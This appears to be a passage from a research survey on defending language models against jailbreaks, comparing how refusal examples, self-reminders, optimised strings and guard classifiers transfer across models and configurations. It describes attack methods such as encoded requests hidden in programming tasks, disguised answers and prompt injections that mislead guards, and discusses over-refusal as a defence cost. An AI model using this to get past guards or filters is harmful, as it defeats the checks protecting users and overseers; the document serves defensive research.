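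The transfer test used 21 of the configurations for development, 55 as targets, and 100 of the candidate examples. Examples tuned on another configuration beat randomly chosen ones on 91% of targets, though this figure is somewhat inflated because Helm and colleagues tuned and tested on the same 99 attacks. Using the nearest configuration instead of a random one improved results by only 1.0 point, probably because tuning had selected the same example for 10 of the 21 development configurations. The defence therefore transferred more easily between system prompts than between models, at least for this small model.

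They also used the map to predict how vulnerable a model is without any defence. In each of 200 trials, they treated 50 models as known and 29 as new, sent each new model a small number of requests, and estimated its attack success rate from the known models closest to it on the map. The best simple method combined this estimate with the new model's results on those requests. The map estimate received 83% of the weight with one request but only 16% with 50, because by then the direct results were fairly reliable.

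One task was to pick out the most vulnerable quarter of models, scored by average precision, which is 1 for a perfect ranking and about 0.25 for a random one. The combined method scored 0.84 with ten requests and 0.94 with 50. Among the 100 Gemma configurations it scored 0.73 and 0.86 respectively, so telling apart different prompts on one model was harder. The map helped only modestly. A standard method from educational testing, which estimates a model's "ability" from which questions it gets right, beat the map alone with ten or more requests. With five requests, that method was off by 12.5 points of ASR on average, and adding the map and the direct results cut the error to 10.8.

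Harmless requests worked about as well as a typical category of harmful ones for placing models on the map, so the map appears to reflect a model's general manner of answering more than its particular weaknesses. The predictions cover only the ASR of undefended models on one set of attacks, and whether they could replace some testing is a separate question.

### The cost in harmless requests

The main weakness of the example defence is over-refusal. Helm and colleagues put 100 harmless requests to the development models, each protected by its own best example. The share of requests that the models answered fell from 73% to 41% as measured by the keyword judge, and from 68% to 47% as measured by GPT-4o-mini.

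Helm and colleagues used 11 development models to compare the fall in ASR, on attacks that had played no part in the tuning, with the rise in refusals of harmless requests. The fall in ASR was 2 points larger than the rise in refusals according to one judge and 2 points smaller according to the other. The harmless requests resembled harmful ones in style, so everyday users would probably see fewer needless refusals. Still, a defence that blocks harmful and harmless requests at about the same rate does not distinguish between them very well, and mostly makes the model more likely to refuse.

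If the example mainly pushes a model towards refusing, the distance findings are largely about which models respond to the same push. Over-refusal did not differ detectably between examples from the nearest model, the same provider and a random development model, so the nearest model's advantage doesn't seem to come from extra refusals. Helm and colleagues tested only this kind of defence, so we don't know whether a more discriminating one would follow the same pattern.

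### Paraphrasing and self-reminders on pairs of models

Smaller studies have moved other defences, usually between two open models. Niloy and Rahaman (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses*, attacked seven open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters and tested defences on two of them, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. Paraphrasing the user's message before the model answers it cut the ASR on Llama from 45% to 5%, but on Mistral the ASR rose from 50% to 60%. A self-reminder (a safety reminder in the system prompt) lowered the ASR on both models, from 45% to 5% on Llama and from 50% to 10% on Mistral.

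These results are only weak evidence that paraphrasing transfers badly and self-reminders transfer well, because each rate comes from 20 prompts. The apparent harm to Mistral is the difference between 10 successes and 12. The 95% intervals run from about 30% to 70% and from 39% to 78%, and Niloy and Rahaman say the difference is too small to support a strong claim.

The fall on Llama, from nine successes to one, is harder to attribute to chance, but the judge that counted the successes was flawed. It recognised refusal phrases only if they contained a straight apostrophe, so it counted refusals with a curly one as successful attacks. In the main experiment, this happened at least 49 times with Llama 3.1 8B, accounting for almost half of the 102 successes recorded against that model. The error created a large gap between two generations of Llama, with an ASR of 16.8% for Llama 3 8B and 40.8%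 for Llama 3.1 8B. A second judge, a language model that assessed the content of the answers, gave 17.2% and 18.4%.

Niloy and Rahaman scored the defence tests only with the faulty judge. Some of Llama's nine original "successes" may therefore have been refusals, and paraphrasing could have lowered the count just by changing how Llama worded those refusals. The self-reminder's result on Llama is uncertain for the same reason.

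Mistral and Llama each worked from their own paraphrases of the input. They received the same instruction to paraphrase, but the quality of their paraphrases may have differed, so the experiment may not have tested the same defence on both models.

A larger experiment avoids some of these problems. In *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack*, Bayoumi, Razavi-Far and Hallaji (2026) put 300 harmful requests to Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, and used the same third model to paraphrase for both. They also let an attacking model revise its prompt up to ten times per request, and measured over-refusal on 250 harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

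| Measure | Qwen 2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| ASR, fixed prompts, no defence | 34.0% | 21.7% |
| ASR, fixed prompts, paraphrasing | 31.3% | 13.7% |
| ASR, fixed prompts, self-reminder | 23.3% | 8.0% |
| ASR, up to ten attempts, no defence | 74.3% | 47.7% |
| ASR, up to ten attempts, self-reminder | 60.3% | 16.3% |
| Harmless requests refused, no defence | 9.6% | 8.0% |
| Harmless requests refused, self-reminder | 10.8% | 22.8% |

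Paraphrasing again helped Llama more, with a reduction of 8.0 points compared with 2.7 for Qwen. But the difference between those reductions is only about one standard error, so even 300 requests per model aren't enough to tell whether the defence works differently on the two models.

The results for the self-reminder are clearer. Against fixed prompts, it reduced attack success by similar amounts on both models, 10.7 points on Qwen and 13.7 on Llama. Against the persistent attacker, it reduced success by 14 points on Qwen and 31 on Llama, a difference of more than three standard errors. With the reminder, Llama also refused nearly three times as many harmless requests, while Qwen's refusals hardly changed. A deployer who tested the reminder only on Qwen would therefore have underestimated both its protection and its side effects on Llama.

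Even the ranking of defences can change between models. Bayoumi and colleagues also tested spotlighting, which marks the user's message as data and tells the model not to follow instructions inside it. On Qwen, a persistent attacker got past spotlighting 56.7% of the time and the self-reminder 60.3% of the time, a difference that was not statistically significant. On Llama, the same kind of attacker got past spotlighting 31.3% of the time, about twice as often as it got past the self-reminder.

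### Earlier claims for portable defence prompts

Xie, Yi and colleagues (2023) reported in *Defending ChatGPT against jailbreak attack via self-reminders* that the self-reminder reduced the success rate of jailbreaks on ChatGPT from 67.2% to 19.3%.

*Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?* (2025) is the broadest test of how well the reminder transfers, covering 59 models with up to about 5 billion parameters and 11 kinds of attack. The reminder never lowered the average attack success rate (ASR) by more than 16%. In model families that were already fairly robust, such as Qwen and Gemma, the ASR fell to between 54% and 86% of its original level. In weaker families it barely changed, and in one, MobileLLaMA, it rose slightly. Some models' responses showed awareness of the need to answer safely but still gave the harmful answer.

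This supports Xu and colleagues' suspicion, based on two models, that a reminder can only work through safety training the model already has. It also explains how the same text can look excellent in one paper and useless in another. But safety training can't be the only factor, because Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B both refused most of Bayoumi and colleagues' fixed prompts without any defence, and the reminder still performed quite differently on the two models.

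Other researchers replaced hand-written reminders with text chosen by an algorithm. Zhou, Li and Wang (2024), in *Robust Prompt Optimization for Defending Language Models Against Jailbreaking Attacks*, searched for a 20-token string that makes a refusal as likely as possible when placed after the user's message. The search alternates between picking the jailbreak that works best against the current string and changing the string's tokens to restore the refusal. They ran the search on Llama 2 7B with 25 harmful instructions and three kinds of jailbreak, then applied the resulting string unchanged to other models.

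The string also transferred well on JailbreakBench, a public test that uses those same three kinds of jailbreak. Against an attack in which a second model keeps rewriting the request, it cut the ASR from 50% to 6% on GPT-4 and from 82% to 16% on Vicuna 13B. It helped Vicuna much less against hand-written jailbreaks, where the ASR fell only from 79% to 70%. Zhou and colleagues suggest that this older model had too little safety training for the string to build on.

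The results were weaker on HarmBench, another public test, which has more varied requests and several attacks that the search had not used. The table gives averages over six attacks.

| Model | ASR without the string | ASR with the string | Points removed | Proportion removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B (source) | 9.7% | 3.2% | 6.5 | 67% |
| Vicuna 13B | 48.0% | 29.6% | 18.4 | 38% |
| GPT-3.5 | 27.2% | 18.5% | 8.7 | 32% |
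| GPT-4 | 19.2% | 15.7% | 3.5 | 18% |

The string lowered the attack success rate by more percentage points on Vicuna and GPT-3.5 than on the model it came from. Proportionally, however, it lost much of its effect on GPT-4, where it stopped less than a fifth of successful attacks, compared with two-thirds on the original model.

Zhou and colleagues tested attackers who could see the string and optimise against it, and reported that it remained effective. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) later used adaptive attacks and far more computation in *The Attacker Moves Second*, and reached an ASR of 96% to 98% on HarmBench with the defence in place.

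A later experiment, on the related problem of prompt injection (hostile instructions hidden in text that a model reads), shows that transfer can be uneven even between one provider's models. *AEGIS* (2025) used an algorithm to improve a detection prompt over eight rounds on GPT-4.1 mini. The final prompt detected 84% of attacks on that model but only 15% on GPT-4.1 nano, a smaller OpenAI model. It detected 98% on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and 39% on the smaller Flash-Lite. Detection depended more on the model's strength than on its provider. However, not all of that 98% came from the tuning, because Gemini 2.5 Flash had already detected 62% of attacks with the initial prompt. The tuning added 36 points there and 35 on Flash-Lite, so the two Gemini models improved by about the same amount from very different starting points.

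### Whether similar models share defences as they share attacks

Researchers understand the transfer of attacks better than the transfer of defences. *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* (Angell, Brinkmann and He, 2025) tested 20 open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families on 10,329 jailbreak prompts, with ten answers per prompt from each model. It examined whether two factors predict that a jailbreak that works on model A will also work on model B. One is the jailbreak's strength on A, defined as the average harmfulness score of A's ten answers. The other is how similarly the two models represent text internally.

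To measure similarity, they fed 10,000 harmless prompts to each model and recorded its internal state about four-fifths of the way through its layers. For every prompt, they listed the 100 other prompts with the closest internal states. If G_A is the set of all such neighbouring pairs in model A, the similarity is

similarity(A, B) = |G_A ∩ G_B| / |G_A ∪ G_B|

which is 1 if the models agree about every neighbour and 0 if they agree about none. The more similar two models were, the better a jailbreak's strength on one predicted its success on the other. No highly similar pair had weak transfer. Some dissimilar pairs had strong transfer, so similarity seems to be enough for attacks to carry over without being necessary.

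Angell and colleagues then made models more alike by training one to imitate another's answers to harmless questions, which in one case raised the similarity from 0.28 to 0.42. In all three pairs they tried, jailbreaks from the imitating model then transferred better to the model it had imitated. This is stronger evidence than a correlation that similarity helps jailbreaks transfer, although the training could have changed other things about the imitator. They infer that jailbreaks exploit a flaw in how models represent text, and that gaps in each model's safety training are only part of the problem.

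The same similarity may also explain the transfer of defences. A refusal example or an optimised string is text in the prompt, so two models that represent text alike should react to it alike. The two predictors also have rough counterparts in Helm and colleagues' results. An example's general quality corresponds to a jailbreak's strength, and distance on the map corresponds to dissimilarity. Quality seems to matter more in those results, since using one good example for every model worked as well as careful matching.

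Angell and colleagues compare models' internal states on harmless prompts, whereas Helm and colleagues compare finished answers, mostly to attacks. Two models could represent a request in the same way but answer it differently because their developers trained them to refuse different things. The distance between answers partly reflects how often each model refuses, which is directly relevant to how much a defence can achieve.

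Attacks and defences also have to meet different standards. Angell and colleagues count a jailbreak as successful on a model if the best of ten answers scores above a threshold, so it only has to exploit a shared weakness once. A defence, however, has to hold across many requests and attacks.

Testing the idea properly would require measuring both kinds of similarity on the same open models, moving defences between them, and accounting for each model's undefended ASR. The imitation experiment would be more informative if someone repeated it with defences, to see whether a defence prompt tuned on the imitator starts to work better on the original. None of the experiments described here does either.

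If similarity between models does help defences transfer, it also makes an attack that gets past the defence on one model more likely to get past it on the other. Bayoumi and colleagues provide a little evidence from dissimilar models. They replayed attacks that had beaten a defended Qwen 2.5 7B once each against Llama 3.1 8B behind the same defence, and only 7% succeeded. Angell and colleagues think that developers cannot fix the shared weakness by strengthening safety training, since an attacker can always train a model to imitate theirs. They recommend classifiers outside the model, which developers can inspect and update separately, but they did not test any.

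## Filters and guard models outside the protected model

A filter outside the target model should transfer more easily than a defence prompt, because it reads only text, and a harmful request is the same text whichever model receives it. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, describe this kind of moderation as effective even after a new jailbreak has succeeded against the target model. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, compared two of Anthropic's filter systems that protected different Claude models. They thought this difference hardly mattered, because the filter largely determines the whole system's robustness.

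### How a guard decides what to block

Most guard models, whether they check inputs or outputs, are language models that a developer has trained further to label text as safe or unsafe. The guard gives each label a raw score z, and software turns the two scores into a probability:

p(unsafe) = e^(z_unsafe) / (e^(z_unsafe) + e^(z_safe))

The system blocks the text if this probability exceeds a threshold. A lower threshold blocks more attacks but also more harmless requests. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried many combinations of thresholds for a pair of input and output guards at Anthropic, and kept the one that caught the most jailbreaks within fixed limits on over-refusal. Their output guard scores the unfinished answer after every token, so it can cut off a harmful answer partway through.

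A guard of this kind doesn't change what the target writes. For a fixed set of attacks, therefore,

residual ASR = (ASR without the guard) × (share of successful attacks that the guard misses)

If a guard is independent of the target model, it misses the same share of successful attacks on every model. The residual ASR still differs between models because their ASRs without the guard differ. A guard that misses 10% of successful attacks leaves a residual ASR of 9% on a model with an unguarded ASR of 90%, and 2% on a model with an unguarded ASR of 20%.

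### Catch rates on different target models

*Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters* (Xin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested six filters against ten kinds of attack on seven target models, using 417 harmful requests and 417 harmless ones on matching topics. Its main measure is the pass rate, the share of attack attempts that a filter flags in neither the prompt nor the answer. Nearly every kind of attack could be detected by at least one filter. The paper also reports that Llama 2 7B and Llama 3.1 8B resisted most attacks, but the attacks that succeeded on them passed the filters more often than those that succeeded on other models.

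That would be evidence against target-independence, but the pass rates can't establish it because they include attempts that the target refused. An output filter has nothing to flag in a refusal, so a target that refuses more often raises the pass rate even though its refusals are harmless. The table gives the results for Llama Guard, Meta's guard model, against an attack in which a second model repeatedly rewrites the request.

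| Target | ASR without filter | Prompts flagged | Answers flagged | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 94% | 87% | 76% | 9% |
| Vicuna 7B | 73% | 82% | 79% | 8% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 68% | 77% | 61% | 16% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 56% | 62% | 31% | 29% |
| GPT-4o | 54% | 38% | 25% | 48% |
| Llama 2 7B | 25% | 75% | 6% | 24% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16% | 67% | 11% | 27% |

On Mistral, 94% of attempts succeeded but only 9% passed the filter, so it must have caught at least 90% of the successful ones. On Llama 3.1, 16% succeeded and 27% passed, so the filter could have missed anywhere from none to all of the successful attempts. Xin and colleagues separate successful attempts from failed ones only for Mistral, so their claim about the Llama models is unproven.

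The share of prompts flagged is better evidence, since an input filter checks only the prompt. That share ranges from 38% on GPT-4o to 87% on Mistral. The filter was the same for every target, but this attack rewords its prompts for each one. For another attack, which uses a fixed fictional template, Llama Guard flagged 87% or 88% of prompts on Llama 3.1, Qwen, Vicuna and both GPT models. So the filter seems to treat a given text the same way whichever model it protects, but attackers send different texts to different models.

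The text that an output guard checks also varies, because each model answers in its own way. Liu and colleagues scored nine guards on answers from ten chat models, mostly from 2023. They used F1, which combines the share of flagged answers that are harmful with the share of harmful answers that the guard flags. Llama Guard 3 scored 91.2% on answers from Starling and 60.0% on answers from Llama 2, and at least seven of the guards did worst on Llama 2.

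I would not read all of that gap as a weakness in the guards.

 

F1 falls when harmful answers are rare, even if the guard's error rates stay the same. A guard that catches 90% of harmful answers and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones has an F1 of 92% when half the answers are harmful, but 63% when one in twenty is. Llama 2 refuses so often that probably few of its answers were harmful. The low score would still matter to a deployer, because a larger share of the guard's blocks would be false alarms.

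Some evidence from Anthropic suggests that the filter matters more than the model it protects. Sharma and colleagues replayed a sample of prompts that human testers had written against a guarded system. The prompts succeeded about 16% of the time on a Claude model without safety training and 14% on one with it. Adding an input guard cut the rate to 2%, and adding an output guard as well cut it to 0.5%. But the testers had been trying to get past guards, often by making their questions look innocent, so the prompts contained little that safety training teaches a model to refuse.

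### New prompts, subjects and languages

A guard that can be placed in front of any model may still fail on text unlike its training data. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) tested guards on 1,300 prompts from public collections and 145 new ones. Qwen3Guard-8B, the best guard on the public prompts, classified 91.0% of them correctly but only 33.8% of the new ones. The paper suggests that the guard had overfitted to public benchmarks or seen them in training. The new prompts were also harder, because they placed requests in plausible professional settings, while the public ones were openly harmful. The test can't separate these explanations, but in either case the public score is a poor guide to how well the guard would classify an attacker's original prompts.

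Guards also differ in which domains they handle best, as *Poly-Guard* (2025) found when it tested 19 of them across eight domains. LLM Guard, for example, excelled on social media. Results were fairly consistent within a domain, so a guard that did well on private messages also tended to do well on community posts and streaming. Testing a guard on part of a domain may therefore help a deployer predict its performance on the rest of that domain, but it is little help in predicting performance in other domains.

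*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), Astroware AI's report on its own guard, offers several reasons for these failures. Training sets reflect the labelling policy of whoever collected them, which may not match the deployer's. They contain too few harmless prompts that share vocabulary with harmful ones, so guards learn to react to words such as "weapon". If other languages appear in the training data mainly to disguise attacks, a guard can learn to treat the language itself as suspicious.

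Astroware AI generated training data from 46 written policies with 2,940 subcategories. It paired harmful prompts with harmless ones on the same subject, and both kinds covered 46 languages. On seven public benchmarks, the version of its guard model with 0.8 billion parameters had an average F1 of 90.9%, missing 9.5% of harmful prompts and flagging 4.3% of harmless ones. A version five times larger raised the F1 to 92.0%, mostly through fewer false alarms. These are strong results for such small models, but Qwen3Guard also did well on public prompts and then did worse on new ones. The averages also don't show whether protection is equal across the 46 languages.

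Different data can also change what a guard's score means. Liu and colleagues measured this with the expected calibration error (ECE). They sorted predictions into groups by confidence and compared each group's average confidence with its accuracy:

ECE = Σ_m (n_m / N) × |accuracy_m − confidence_m|

Calibration error is the average gap between a guard model's confidence and its accuracy, with predictions grouped by confidence and each group weighted by its size. Llama Guard 3's calibration error on prompts was 7.6% on one benchmark and 33.4% on another, so a score of 0.8 can correspond to quite different risks in two products. WildGuard, another guard model, had an F1 of 92.8% on jailbreak prompts but a calibration error of 34.9%. Several guards also gave most of their predictions a confidence above 90%, which leaves a deployer little room to adjust the threshold.

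Liu and colleagues tried two corrections that need no retraining. Temperature scaling divides the guard's raw scores by a constant fitted to labelled examples, and it worked better for answers. Contextual calibration corrects a guard's bias towards one label without needing labelled examples, and it worked well for prompts. Neither method changes how the guard ranks texts by risk, so they can't fix a guard that rates a harmful prompt as less risky than a harmless one.

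### Text that the target understands and the guard does not

Wei and colleagues argue that a safety mechanism must be as sophisticated as the model it protects, which applies directly to guards. One attack that Xin and colleagues tested hides an encoded request inside a programming task. OpenAI's moderation filter flagged only 1% to 10% of these prompts, depending on the target.

This blind spot matters more when the target model can follow the encoding. On GPT-4o, the attack succeeded 71% of the time without a filter, and 41% of attempts passed OpenAI's filter at both stages, so at least 12% of attempts must have both obtained a harmful answer and passed the filter. On Vicuna, 81% of attempts passed, but the attack succeeded only 12% of the time without a filter, so at most 12% could have done both. The filter may well have let more harm through with GPT-4o, although its pass rate alone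 makes it look far worse with Vicuna.

A more capable guard can close some of this gap. Xin and colleagues used OpenAI's reasoning model o3 as a filter, and it flagged about 97% or more of the encoded prompts. It also flagged 14% of plain harmless requests on sensitive topics, compared with 6% for Llama Guard, and took about seven seconds per sample, compared with a few hundredths of a second for Llama Guard. InjecGuard, a small filter designed to detect prompt injection, flagged every encoded prompt but only 47% of plain harmful requests. It was presumably reacting to the format, so it might also block harmless code from programmers who send it in a similar form.

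Output guards can catch encoded attacks if the model answers in plain language, as GPT-4o often did. Attackers can get around this by having the model disguise its answer too. Cunningham and colleagues found that some disguised answers looked harmless to a guard that couldn't see the question, and replaced Anthropic's input guard with an "exchange classifier" that reads both. Disguises also reduce the target model's performance. Two attacks that split up the request and obscured the answer cut Claude Opus 4's score on a difficult science test from 74% to 32% in one case and 49% in the other. A more capable model might lose less, which would make the same disguise more dangerous even if the guard stayed the same.

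### Screening prompts with small draft models

An input guard has to judge a prompt without knowing what answer it will produce. *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* proposes a cheap way to find out, based on the fact that jailbreaks often transfer between models. A very small draft model answers the prompt several times before the target sees it. Llama Guard 2 reads the prompt with each draft answer, and the system blocks the prompt if

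(1/b) Σ_i ℓ_i > τ

where b is the number of drafts, ℓ_i is 1 if the guard flags draft i and 0 if it doesn't, and τ is the threshold. With the 20 drafts and threshold of 0.15 used in the main tests, four flagged drafts are enough. The jailbreak doesn't have to work on the draft model every time, because harmless prompts almost never produce an unsafe draft.

The target models were Llama 3 70B, Qwen 1.5 72B and Phi-3 medium. With drafts from a model of 125 million parameters, Llama Guard 2 missed on average 32% fewer attacks than when it read only the prompt, and 17% fewer than when it read the target's real answer. All three arrangements let through about 98% of harmless prompts. Screening with drafts took 0.4 to 1.4 seconds to stop an attack, while waiting for the target's full answer took up to nine seconds on Phi-3 and more than five minutes on Qwen.

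The benefit of screening drafts varied widely. The 17% average improvement has a standard deviation of 45%, so screening drafts sometimes worked less well than screening the real answer. Compared with reading only the prompt, it reduced misses by 57% for an attack that optimises a string of characters, but by only 8% for one that evolves readable prompts. The optimised strings transferred to the small draft models up to 88% of the time, and the readable prompts usually less than 20%. Transfer also depended on the target. Prompts about violence that were optimised against Llama 3 or Phi-3 worked on two of the draft models 70% to 90% of the time, while those optimised against Qwen often worked less than 20% of the time. The performance of a guard that screens drafts therefore depends partly on how much the draft model and the target have in common.

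The paper discusses adaptive attacks but doesn't run any. It argues that an attacker would struggle to optimise a prompt that works on the target but fails on the draft model, because the two models divide text into different tokens. This is reasonable for automated optimisation, but an attacker might not need to optimise a prompt. A request in a language or encoding that the draft model is too small to handle would probably produce only harmless nonsense in the drafts.

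### Guards for one narrow harm

A guard that has to recognise only one kind of harm should be easier to build and to transfer. *Jailbreak Defense in a Narrow Domain* (Wang, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tested this on one task, stopping a model from helping someone make a bomb. Human judges counted an answer as harmful only if it gave practical details well beyond those in an encyclopedia article. For each guard, the researchers found the threshold that would block every successful jailbreak, then measured what share of ordinary requests the guard would refuse at that threshold. They considered a guard broken if that share exceeded 5%.

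Each defence, including safety training and extra training on known jailbreaks, failed against at least one attack. All five existing guards stopped a set of 321 known jailbreaks without refusing any ordinary requests. To stop a prompt injection written to deceive the guard, they would have had to refuse between 31% and 100% of ordinary requests. The guard based on GPT-4o would have had to refuse all of them, although it needed to refuse no more than 0.24% to stop the other attacks tested on it. Its greater ability seems to have helped it recognise harm but also made it easier to mislead with instructions. Wang and colleagues built a guard that resisted the injection, but one of the 321 known jailbreaks consistently beat it. The share of ordinary requests refused is a severe measure, because a single jailbreak with a low score can lower the refusal threshold for all requests.

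Sharma and colleagues took a different approach to narrow harms, called constitutional classifiers. The developers first write a constitution, which lists permitted and forbidden kinds of content. A language model without safety training then writes sample requests and answers for each item, and software translates, rewords and disguises them. The developers train the classifiers on the results, and can cover another harm by editing the constitution and generating new data.

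The first version withstood extensive testing by hired attackers but refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai. A revised version, aimed at chemical weapons and protecting Claude 3.5 Sonnet, cut the success rate of automated jailbreaks from 86% to under 5%. It increased refusals of real conversations by 0.38 percentage points and computation by 23.7%. With a broader constitution covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the revised method wrongly refused about 1.7% of traffic. The increase in refusals was more noticeable for questions about chemistry, so this guard would probably refuse more legitimate requests in a chemistry tutor than in a general chatbot.

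The version that Cunningham and colleagues describe is much cheaper, partly because it is no longer wholly outside the target. A linear probe, which is a simple weighted sum, reads the internal activations of Claude Sonnet 4.5 as it writes. The probe passes about 5.5% of exchanges to a separate guard model, and the system combines their raw scores:

z_final = 0.55 × z_probe + 0.45 × z_classifier

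In a month-long trial on real traffic, the system flagged 0.05% of queries, recording its decisions without enforcing them. It needed 3.5% as much extra computation as the previous generation of guards. The probe adds little computation because it reuses activations the target has already computed. By the paper's estimate, a probe on a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for even a small separate guard. The probe and the guard also tend to make different mistakes, so using both works better than using either alone. But the probe's weights fit one model's activations, so a developer who changes the target has to train a new probe.

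### Which parts of a guard are portable

A separate guard's software can run in front of almost any model, and a written policy can move with it. The guard's other parts need to be rechecked or reset after a move, for different reasons.

| Part of the guard | When the target model changes | When the users or subject change |
|---|---|---|
| Policy text | It carries over | The deployer checks that it forbids and permits the right things |
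| Threshold | An output guard needs a check on the new model's answers | The deployer sets it again on the product's own traffic |
| Coverage of attacks and topics | Testers try attacks adapted to the new model | Testers add harmful and harmless requests from the new subject |
| Languages and encodings | Testers look for any that the new model understands and the guard does not | Testers include the languages that users write in |
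| Probe on the target's activations | The developer trains a new one | The deployer checks its false alarms again |

The threshold is the easiest of these to set again, because a deployer can measure over-refusal on ordinary traffic without any jailbreaks. Cunningham and colleagues set two systems to refuse 0.1% of conversations in a public collection, and on Anthropic's traffic the systems refused 0.073% and 0.038%. Measuring how many attacks the guard misses is harder because it requires attacks that work on the new target, which a deployer with only the old test set may not have.

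## Experiments that keep the model and change its configuration

A deployer can keep the same model but rewrite its system prompt, switch on reasoning, compress its weights or train it further on company data. Any of these changes can affect how often the model itself refuses and, separately, how much an added defence helps. In the notation above, the first effect is the change in ASR(m, a, c, ∅) as c changes, and the second is the change in how much a defence d lowers that rate.

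Most of the experiments below measure only the first effect. That effect matters even if an added guard misses the same share of successful attacks as before, because the attack success rate (ASR) with the guard still rises in proportion to the ASR without it.

### System prompts that have nothing to do with safety

Park and colleagues tested whether an ordinary system prompt can change how well a model resists a jailbreak. They used seven open models from 2023 and 2024: Llama 2 7B and 13B, Llama 3 8B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, Mistral 7B v0.2 and Vicuna 7B. Each of their five system prompts gave the model a personality based on one of the "Big Five" traits from psychology.

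Park and colleagues chose one attack for each level of access. In the black-box attack, a second model keeps rewriting the request. The grey-box attack optimises a string of text, and the white-box attack evolves readable prompts. They generated each attack once for 50 harmful requests, with the model in its default configuration, and then sent the same text to the model under every personality. They set the temperature to zero, so random sampling can't explain differences between personalities. Without a jailbreak, none of the 50 requests succeeded under any system prompt.

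These are six of the 21 combinations of model and attack:

| Model and attack | Default | Openness | Conscientiousness | Extraversion | Agreeableness | Neuroticism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, grey-box | 2% | 14% | 58% | 16% | 10% | 44% |
| Llama 2 7B, white-box | 16% | 16% | 16% | 18% | 18% | 18% |
| Llama 2 13B, grey-box | 14% | 38% | 14% | 18% | 6% | 22% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, grey-box | 90% | 82% | 86% | 38% | 52% | 72% |
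| Llama 3.1 8B, white-box | 54% | 58% | 42% | 36% | 2% | 48% |
| Mistral 7B, white-box | 8% | 10% | 8% | 20% | 18% | 18% |

At least one personality raised the ASR in 18 of the 21 combinations, which is close to what chance would produce. If the six configurations were ranked at random by ASR, at least one of the five personalities would rank above the default about five times in six, or in 17 or 18 of the 21 combinations. Nine of the 18 rises were only 2 to 4 percentage points, or one or two requests out of 50. In 12 combinations, at least one personality lowered the ASR.

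The largest shifts are much harder to dismiss. The conscientious personality raised the grey-box attack's ASR on Llama 2 7B from 2% to 58%, and the agreeable one lowered the white-box attack's ASR on Llama 3.1 8B from 54% to 2%. The increase on Llama 2 7B also appeared on the full set of 520 requests from which the 50 came, where the ASR rose from a default of 1.5% to 54%. But on two other sets of requests, the same attack never succeeded on Llama 2 7B under any of the six configurations, so the size of the effect also depends on the requests.

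Park and colleagues conclude that a personality's effect on safety depends on the combination of prompt, model and attack. The conscientious personality, which made Llama 2 7B much more vulnerable to one attack, made no difference to Llama 2 13B under the same attack, or to Llama 2 7B under the white-box attack. The agreeable one protected Llama 3.1 8B but more than doubled the white-box attack's success on Mistral. A deployer therefore can't assume that a personality that did well in someone else's test will make their own product safer.

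The wording of a personality prompt also changes its effect. Park and colleagues tested ten paraphrases of each personality on Llama 2 13B with the grey-box attack. The traits stayed in the same order, from openness (average ASR 47%) down to agreeableness (18%), so the prompt's meaning has some influence. However, every average was 6 to 17 points above the result for the original wording. The original agreeable prompt lowered the ASR from 14% to 6%, while its paraphrases raised it to 18% on average.

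Personality descriptions are an unusual kind of system prompt, so Park and colleagues also tested 15 role prompts from a public collection, such as tutor, editor and engineer. On Llama 2 13B, which had a baseline ASR of 14%, the ASR ranged from 4% with a performance engineer prompt to 64% with a philosophy tutor prompt. On Llama 2 7B, all 15 prompts raised the ASR, from 2% to between 10% and 86%. The risky roles often differed between the two models. For example, a data analyst prompt gave an ASR of 74% on the 7B model and 12% on the 13B model.

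The defences failed more consistently for some types of harm than for others. In the 520-request test on Llama 2 7B, they failed under all six configurations for eight of the 12 requests about terrorism (67%), compared with 12% of the 162 requests for malicious software.

Park and colleagues suggest publishing a stability score alongside the ASR:

SSI = 1 − 2 × (standard deviation of ASR across configurations)

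Against the grey-box attack, Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B have similar ASRs in their default configurations (88% and 90%), but their stability scores are 0.88 and 0.62. The stability score isn't enough by itself, since a model that every attack beats in every configuration would score a perfect 1. The highest ASR across the configurations a deployer uses is probably more informative.

### Replaying an attack in a new configuration

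Because the attacks were replayed, a fall in ASR doesn't necessarily mean that a configuration is safer. The drop from 54% to 2% for an agreeable Llama 3.1 8B might only mean that an attack tuned for one configuration doesn't work in another, and an adaptive attacker would tune a new one.

Park and colleagues tried this for the grey-box attack by regenerating it under each personality. The ASR didn't rise overall, and the largest change on any model was a 12-point fall. But about 80% of the optimised strings were identical to the originals, so the attack had barely adapted. They didn't regenerate the other two attacks, including the one that produced the 54% to 2% result.

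They also did not test any added defence. The evidence on added defences comes from Helm and colleagues, who ran Gemma 3 4B under 100 system prompts. Refusal examples tuned under one prompt still helped under most of the others.

### A refusal-related direction inside the model

Each layer of a language model represents the text it has read as long lists of numbers, called activations. In 2024 Arditi and colleagues found that refusal in safety-trained models depends on a particular direction in the space of these activations. Park and colleagues looked for a similar direction that could explain the effect of system prompts.

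They used Llama 2 13B and the grey-box attack, with 50 requests under six configurations, which gave 300 cases. For each case they recorded the activations h at the last token before the model began to answer. They then trained a simple classifier to predict whether the jailbreak would succeed:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

The vector w is the direction, b is a constant, and w·h measures how far along the direction a case lies. On cases held out of its training, the classifier ranked a random success above a random failure about 97% of the time. Park and colleagues also averaged w·h for each configuration, and these averages had a correlation of 0.94 with the ASR.

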